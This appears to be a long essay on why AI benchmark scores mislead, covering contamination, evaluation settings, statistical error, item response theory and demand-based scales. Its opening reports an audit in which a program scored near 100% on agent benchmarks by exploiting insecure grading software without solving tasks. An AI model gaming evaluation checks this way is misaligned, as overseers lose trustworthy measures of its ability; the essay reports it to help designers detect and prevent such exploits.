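Even a benchmark with sound tasks and tests can produce a meaningless score if the software that runs it is insecure. In April 2026, Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight prominent benchmarks for agents. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team built a program to exploit weaknesses in the evaluation software. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which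 tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

The researchers attribute the problem to poor isolation between the agents and the software that evaluates them. Their result shows that a program can score highly on these benchmarks without any ability to do the tasks. It does not show that any company's published score came about this way, since the team wrote its program to do this. Evaluators need to examine a particular agent's logs to rule that out. Before releasing a benchmark, designers can also run a program that attempts none of the tasks and check that it scores zero.

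### Contamination and unequal preparation

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include a benchmark's questions, discussions of the answers, or the sources the designers took the items from. The harm depends on how people use the scores. If every model was trained on roughly the same share of the items, the scores are all too high but still rank the models correctly.

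*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares 47 public models' answers to questions from four benchmarks with their answers to paraphrases of those questions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. A model with the relevant skill should do about equally well on both versions, while one that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. To check the method, Xiao and Cheng applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. After a correction for differences in difficulty, those models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original questions. One of them dropped 17 places on GSM8K when ranked by the paraphrases. But none of the 47 public models moved more than three places overall, and their rankings on the original and paraphrased questions were almost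 identical (a correlation of 0.997).

The evidence on more recent models is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns models into assistants. The paper identifies the leaked items for each model and gives the model no credit for them. Across 20 benchmark results, the average for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only about 1.5 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the ERNIE model fell from a perfect 100 to 3.66.

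The adjusted score of 3.66% is a lower limit on the share of such problems the model can solve. The adjustment treats every leaked item as a failure, although the model might have solved many of them unaided. The original score of 100% is no better as an estimate, because nearly all of it came from leaked items. The two studies are compatible, because Xiao and Cheng also found, in a simulation, that rankings change once some models benefit much more than others. The older models they studied had mostly benefited about equally, but these four had not.

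A model can also have an unfair advantage without having seen any of the test items, because its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar exercises and a rival on only a few. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares this to a weaker student preparing better for an exam than a stronger one. His remedy is to train every model on the same examples of the task before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this in a 2026 paper from the same institute, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Benchmarks of similar skills often rank models differently, and they found that equal preparation brought the rankings into closer agreement.

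*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no separate training data. Before preparation, the models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. Afterwards the two rankings were much more alike, which suggests part of the original disagreement came from familiarity with one type of question. But a model's rank after extra training indicates how good it could become at the task, and a customer who will use the model as it comes may care more about the unadjusted result.

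The main remedies for contamination are to keep items private, replace them regularly, or alter them:

- **Private items.** The designers of *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publish a leaderboard but not the test set behind it. This makes leaks less likely, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results or look for faulty items. Independent researchers found many of the defects in SWE-bench and its successor only because the tasks were public.
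- **Refreshed items.** *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents a system that generates new questions. To look for memorisation, its designers hid one of the answer options and asked models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded far less often on the new questions than on those of existing benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because the generated options follow a pattern. New questions also need the same checks for errors as old ones.
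- **Perturbed items.** Evaluators can reword a question or change its numbers, but this may make it harder. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases. Their method also missed models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, until they added newly written questions.

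### Rankings and "general" ability

Even a benchmark with no faulty items may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because any dataset is finite and reflects the choices of the people who made it. One of their examples is GLUE, then a popular test of language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received about 30 suggestions, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. The resulting tasks did not follow any theory of what understanding language involves. ImageNet, the leading test of image recognition, took 45% of its pictures from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

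Raji and colleagues thought more data would not help, since a larger dataset would still be a particular collection. They wanted benchmarks to test concrete, clearly limited tasks. For broader questions, they proposed other methods, including systematically designed test suites, error analysis, and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time.

Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and distort the picture of what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that they are fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He defends them by arguing that they have been good at ranking models. Image-recognition models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in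 size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. However, the models' accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets.

If Hardt is right, an arbitrary collection of pictures can still identify the better method, which answers the complaint that such collections are arbitrary. It doesn't support the claims that Raji and colleagues attacked, because a ranking can identify the best classifier without showing whether it is accurate enough to rely on. They quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that anyone who plans to eat a mushroom needs 99% or more.

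Hardt's best evidence also comes from conditions that no longer hold. The ImageNot researchers trained every model on the same data, but the companies behind today's language models choose their own and rarely disclose it in full. Modern benchmarks also often combine many tasks, and Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models. These problems, the re-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified and the fall of the ERNIE model suggest that a ranking should be trusted only when the models have had comparable preparation and the grader is sound.

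### Solved open problems as evidence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they use the failure of SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks to reject the best-known evidence against them. But they concede that an inflated score does not show that a capability is absent, only that the benchmark cannot establish its presence. Faults can also make models look worse than they are, as the defects that OpenAI found in the tests did.

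Open problems provide evidence that doesn't depend on an answer key. When OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture about Erdős's distance problem, there was no solution for it to have memorised. Mathematicians can check such a proof, and so can a proof checker once someone has written it in a formal language. The main contamination risk is that an old paper everyone has overlooked already solved the problem.

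Solved problems are a much weaker measure of how often models succeed than a benchmark is. Companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, and they rarely publish their failures. A system that solved one open problem in five and a system that solved one in a thousand could lead to the same announcement. Even the success rates that OpenAI reported for the Erdős problem apply only to that problem, which people know about because the model solved it. People may also have helped by choosing a promising problem or suggesting an approach, in which case they deserve some of the credit.

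One success is still enough to test a claim that something cannot happen. Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. A proof that nobody had written before is such a sequence, so the prediction has failed in at least one area of mathematics. They could reply that their central argument concerns open-ended situations, such as a conversation in which people's intentions keep shifting, whereas mathematics has fixed rules. A solved problem does not answer that argument. It also does not replace the lost evidence from SWE-bench Verified, because a model that disproves a conjecture in geometry may not be good at repairing software.

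## How test settings and chance affect a score

Even on a sound benchmark, the same model can get quite different scores, partly because evaluators run the test differently and partly by chance. The bug-repair agent's evaluators had to choose a prompt, a temperature, a scaffold, a company to run the model, a token budget and a time limit. Different choices could have moved the agent's 70% score by ten points or more.

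### The settings of one run

The prompt is the text that gives the model its task, and evaluators word it differently even for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Two of the four tell the model to think step by step, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it takes the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The settings may not explain that spread, because repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

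Temperature can matter more for agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0 to make results more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it also changes how the model behaves.

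Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Several providers often offer the same open model, and Epoch AI compared them on GPQA-Diamond with everything else held constant. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which cites Epoch AI's chart. Some providers rejected requests that came too quickly, cut answers short, or allowed less output than they advertised. For this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers.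 It doesn't normally handle failures this way for the scores it publishes, so these differences show how much a careless test can distort a score but don't measure the usual error in published scores.

An agent's score also depends on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six settings for memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended limits strictly enforced. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources only prevented crashes. Above that, they also let the agent succeed with methods that need more memory or processing power. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools, and under tight limits they run out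 of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. Anthropic advises treating leads of less than 3 points sceptically unless evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

Time limits can also decide results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task a limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Its maintainers also adopted a numbering system in which a change to the first digit of the version number means that evaluators must run their models again.

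### How success grows with the token budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, although this test had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget is already about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

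Part of the improvement depends on the scoring rule. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and most of the benchmarks counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Someone without the answers could not count on the larger gain.

In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. One likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for some week-long tasks. Each increase in the budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks. A score at one budget is a single point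 on the curve of success against budget, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve.

### The standard error of a score

Even with every setting fixed, chance affects which tasks end up in a benchmark and whether the agent solves them on a given day. Suppose the agent would solve a proportion p of a large pool of similar tasks, and evaluators draw n of them independently. Each task scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of one such score, its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

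SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 350 successes in 500 tasks, the best estimate of p is 0.7, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 66% to 74%. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

That interval is for a claim about similar tasks in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on such tasks generalized accuracy. It distinguishes this from benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular items in the benchmark. An agent that always solves the same 350 of the 500 tasks has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%, with no uncertainty.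 If an agent instead had a 70% chance of solving each task, its score would vary by about 2 points from run to run. After one run, the standard error for generalized accuracy is the same for both agents. Ten runs would reduce the second agent's standard error to about 0.65 points but leave the first's unchanged, because only new tasks could reduce it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A temperature of 0 did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way computers group requests can still change a token. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then fixed the bug, while the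 other put its change in the wrong place. With typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

### Comparing two systems item by item

Suppose a second agent repairs 365 of the same 500 bugs, or 73%. If evaluators treat the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point lead runs from −2.6 to 8.6, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

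This calculation does not account for the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks, many of which are easy or hard for both. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the agents on each item, which removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Suppose the rival solved 30 tasks that the first agent missed, and missed 15 that the first agent solved. Each of the 30 counts as +1, each of the 15 as −1, and the rest as 0. The variance of these differences is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089, and the standard error is √(0.089/500), or 1.3 points. The interval is now 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero.

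The same two totals could also come from models that disagree on many more tasks. If the rival had won 100 tasks and lost 85, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the lead would again be inconclusive. Readers can't tell these cases apart from two percentages, so developers need to publish results for each item. Even paired comparisons need large benchmarks to detect small differences. In one of Miller's examples, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference.

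### Related items

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages, since a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for how strongly the results within each group are correlated. When Miller applied them in 2024 to DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

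For groups of equal size, the correction multiplies the standard error by approximately √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies their details. For ten templates with ten variants each and a ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is about 2.8. This raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the 9.2 points by which the scores actually varied. Without the correction, intervals meant to contain the right value 95% of the time did so only about half the time.

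On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that differences between projects account for only about 3.4% of the variation in a typical agent's results. But because the benchmark averages 42 tasks per project, the same formula would raise the agent's standard error from 2 points to about 3.2. For a claim about Python projects in general, the interval would then be 64% to 76%. It should be wider still, because nearly half the tasks come from Django. Twelve projects are also too few to estimate the correction reliably from one agent's results, so Qiu estimates it from the public results of earlier agents. Ten earlier agents were enough for a typical new agent.

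Reported error bars often don't reflect these problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

### Success in one of several tries, or in all of them

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, matters to people who can try again. People who need the system to work every time care about pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. If a system solves a task with probability p on each independent try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. Evaluators average these values over all the tasks.

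The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders:

| Agent | One try | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never the others | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Agent B is better for a mathematician who can easily discard failed attempts using a proof checker. It is also more worrying if used by an attacker who needs to break in only once. Agent A is better for processing refunds, at least if the company knows which tasks it can handle.

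To estimate the two measures, evaluators run each task more than k times and count how many of the possible sets of k runs contain at least one success, and how many contain only successes. If a system succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. At least one run succeeds in 24 of those pairs and both succeed in 3, so pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%. The gap can be large for real agents. With one of its scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per try. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five.

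### When every try fails

The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work when a system never succeeds. With 0 successes in 50 tries, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. A better method is to calculate how high the true success rate could be before 50 failures in a row became implausible. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 independent failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.058, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. For larger numbers of tries (n), this upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a success.

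Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that the usual intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions that still works when there are no successes. For 0 successes in 50 tries, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%. This upper limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

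None of these methods can detect under-elicitation, which is a failure to get the system's best performance. The formulas use only the number of tries and the number of successes, so they can't show whether the scaffold was poor or the budget too small. Suppose evaluators ran AISI's 20-hour simulated cyberattack 3,000 times with a limit of 10 million tokens, and every run failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.1%, which might be correct for that budget. But some models complete the attack with larger budgets, and more runs at 10 million tokens wouldn't reveal that. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the grader.

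### Small and nested evaluations

Agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have only a few results in each category. Suppose an agent solves about 70% of the tasks in nine categories of a security test and none of the three tasks in the tenth. The estimated success rate for the tenth category would be 0% using its results alone and nearly 70% using the results from all categories combined. A hierarchical model produces an estimate between these two, based on how much it estimates that the categories differ. This method is called partial pooling. The tenth category's own results count for more as they accumulate. With only three, the model may overestimate the agent's chances in that category if its tasks really are of a different kind.

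*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from AISI that fits such models to evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The software can represent repeated runs within items, items within categories and categories within wider fields, as well as the effects of different scaffolds. It produces a range of plausible success rates with a probability for each. If a safety policy sets a threshold of 25%, evaluators can then report how probable it is that the true rate exceeds it. This is useful because scores of 24.9% and 25.1% should not lead to opposite decisions. Evaluators have to state their initial assumptions and check that the model fits, and the model still can't account for a better scaffold that nobody tried.

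Keller and colleagues applied a related method to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check. The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about logical fallacies and one about tables. Results on the same question were less consistent in the fallacies set, so repeated runs would improve precision more there. New questions would help more in the tables set, where results varied more from one question to another.

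## Estimating an ability from many test results

Someone who wants help with mathematics cares more about a model's general mathematical ability than its score on GSM8K, which also depends on that benchmark's question format, mistakes and history of leaks. Other mathematics tests have different peculiarities, so evaluators combine results from many tests, hoping that these peculiarities will cancel out and leave an estimate of that ability. Peculiarities that the tests share, such as a multiple-choice format, don't cancel out.

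### Composite indices

The simplest way to combine results is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which covers nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A company with other priorities could reasonably choose different categories and weights. For example, 5% of the index rewards models for a low rate of hallucination (making up false answers), which some people would call reliability, not intelligence.

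The weights determine how much a gain on each test raises the index. A model can gain three index points by solving about 20 more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, by scoring 60 percentage points higher on AutomationBench-AA (a test of office workflows), or by adding 400 points to its Elo rating on AA-Briefcase (a set of simulated business projects). An Elo rating rises when a model's work wins comparisons with other models' work.

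A lead of 20 points on the index could therefore mean that a model scores 20 points higher in every category, or 80 points higher in one and no better in the other three. Raschka lists category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which average 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score but be better at coding and worse at knowledge work. Scores from different versions of the index aren't strictly comparable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly because the grading changed. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for each model on its own aggregate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which helps readers judge whether a lead is real.

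### The Rasch model

A simple average gives an easy item as much credit as a hard one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates the difficulty of each item together with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability (θ) minus difficulty (b):

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b, or equivalently p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

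Here p is the probability of success. If ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and at two units higher it is about 88%. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so software takes a table of which systems solved which items and searches for the values that make those results most probable. Only the differences between values matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

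If every system attempts the same items, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as a count of correct answers would. The model is more useful when systems have taken different tests. Suppose one system solves 70% of a set of items with difficulty 0, and another solves 50% of a set with difficulty 2. The first has the higher average, but its estimated ability is 0.85, compared with 2 for the second. The model predicts that the second system would solve 88% of the easier items. Evaluators can put both sets on one scale only if some systems have attempted both or some items appear in both.

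The Rasch model also shows why a gain of 20 percentage points doesn't always represent the same improvement in ability. On items of equal difficulty, going from 40% to 60% correct takes an increase of 0.8 units of ability, while going from 79% to 99% takes 3.3.

These results depend on strong assumptions. A single ability must account for success on all the items, and every item must separate strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. Lucky guesses must not matter, and among systems of equal ability, success on one item must not make success on another more likely. Benchmarks often violate these assumptions. Lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice tests, and a leaked item is easy only for the systems that have seen it. More elaborate versions of the model give each item its own slope (how sharply it separates systems) and guessing rate, but they don't solve the problem of leaks.

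### Factor models and model size

In a factor model, a few hidden factors produce the correlations between task scores. Each score is a weighted sum of these factors plus an error specific to the task. Researchers interpret a factor by looking at the tasks in which it has the most weight.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The data come from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so the results describe older models. Using an ordinary factor model, Kearns found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had interpreted a similar factor as general artificial ability. Kearns suspected it mostly reflected model size,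 because larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

Scaling laws instead predict performance from a model's size. A later variant, observational scaling laws, condenses many scores into a few components and predicts performance from those. It doesn't account for measurement error, so it can count the effects of a test's wording as capability. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the AI model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Each task score depends on the capabilities through an S-shaped curve, plus an error for that task.

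This model found three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning, and reasoning over several steps. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced nearly the same split, so the curve, rather than the information about size, probably split the dominant factor. Adding size made the fit slightly worse in absolute terms, though better on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity.

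Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one task at a time and estimating the capabilities from the other 18. He calibrated each method on the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task, then used it to predict the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. Structured capabilities predicted better than size alone on all 19 tasks. Their lead over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis is therefore good evidence that results on other tasks add information beyond size, but weak evidence that Kearns's method is the best way to use them.

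### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Statistical methods can always extract a factor, but people choose its name. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual names match the results. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

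To test convergent and discriminant validity, they compared how similarly benchmarks in the same group ranked the models with how similarly benchmarks in different groups did. They also took pairs of benchmarks and fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. They hid 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them. They measured this by the AUC, the chance that a version assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

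Capability benchmarks mostly agreed with others in their group, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks in other groups, except for those on summarisation. Allowing separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. These results don't support treating reasoning and knowledge scores as measures of different abilities.

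Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities that improve together as developers make models larger and train them better. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, so a study of children of all ages might have trouble separating them. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between groups does not remove the effect of general ability. Removing it would be a fairer test of whether reasoning and knowledge can be told apart.

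Safety benchmarks agreed much less, even within a group. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may be poor, or "bias" may cover several things that aren't correlated. Desai and colleagues compare the second possibility to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not be correlated.

The clearest separation was between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Allowing separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for pairs with one test of each kind, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. However, a single tendency towards caution could also produce this result, because the Rasch model can't represent an inverse relationship with one shared ability.

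Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement in model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers. Format therefore accounts for some of the agreement between benchmarks, and so for some of any factor that researchers extract from them.

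The study also found that some benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. A question might say that Maria and John go to the gym together, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. On average, the correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models, but an improvement may show only that a model has become better at noticing missing information.

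### The circularity objection

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that such estimates are circular when they rest on performance data alone. An item counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as having low ability because it failed items that others solved. The numbers don't show what makes an item hard or how to write a new item of a given difficulty, and two items with the same difficulty may require completely different skills.

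The paper compares a benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight indicators react, so the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. This number tends to rise with heat, but a different set of indicators would give a different result. The Rasch model could also show that the chocolate reacts to most cups of tea and one of the tubes to very few, but not why.

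Voudouris and colleagues also object that the estimates depend on which other systems took the test. Adding stronger systems or removing weaker ones can change a system's estimated ability, even though the system itself is the same. They consider this especially serious in AI, where few systems are available for comparison and those are often closely related.

A defender of the Rasch model can answer part of this objection. If the model's assumptions hold, the estimated differences in difficulty between items should be the same, apart from chance, whichever systems are tested. But the assumptions often fail, and when some systems have seen the answers or are unusually good at one type of item, the estimates depend on which systems are included. Circular estimates can still be useful for prediction, as Desai and colleagues' test with hidden answers shows. The objection is stronger when evaluators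 treat the estimate as a measure of some property of the system itself, such as its capacity for reasoning.

Without rejecting item response theory, Voudouris and colleagues propose that evaluators define and measure what makes a task demanding before they test any system. For arithmetic, this might be the number of digits or steps. An evaluator could then report, for example, that a system multiplies 12-digit numbers correctly half the time, which can be understood without comparing it to other systems. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that this is now practical for AI because language models can cheaply rate the difficulty of items using written instructions, and evaluators can test a system on thousands of items, which is rarely feasible with people.

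### Scales of task demands

José Hernández-Orallo, one of Voudouris's co-authors, also worked on *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents 18 rubrics for rating how much a task demands of a system, from 0 to 5 or more. Most cover abilities such as logical reasoning or areas of knowledge such as natural science. Two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement).

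A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers group items by their level on that scale, leaving out any item that makes a higher demand on another scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an accuracy of 62% on the items used to estimate that ability. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Results from other models would not affect the estimate.

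The ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logical reasoning, below the model's abilities of 4.5 and 4.3. Typical items in the hard version of OlymMATH have demands of 4 or 5 on some scales.

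The models' ability profiles also suggest that reasoning and knowledge can vary separately. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size, whereas models that write out their reasoning before answering did better on the reasoning scales, even when they were fairly small. Correlations across a broad mix of models may hide this difference.

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to estimate its chance of success from an item's demand ratings. The average AUC, weighted towards the more accurate models, was:

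| Items to predict | AUC |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new ones. A benchmark average gives every item the same chance of success, so its AUC is 0.5. An AUC of 0.75 is useful for deciding which questions to send to which model, but too low to rely on for a single important task. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

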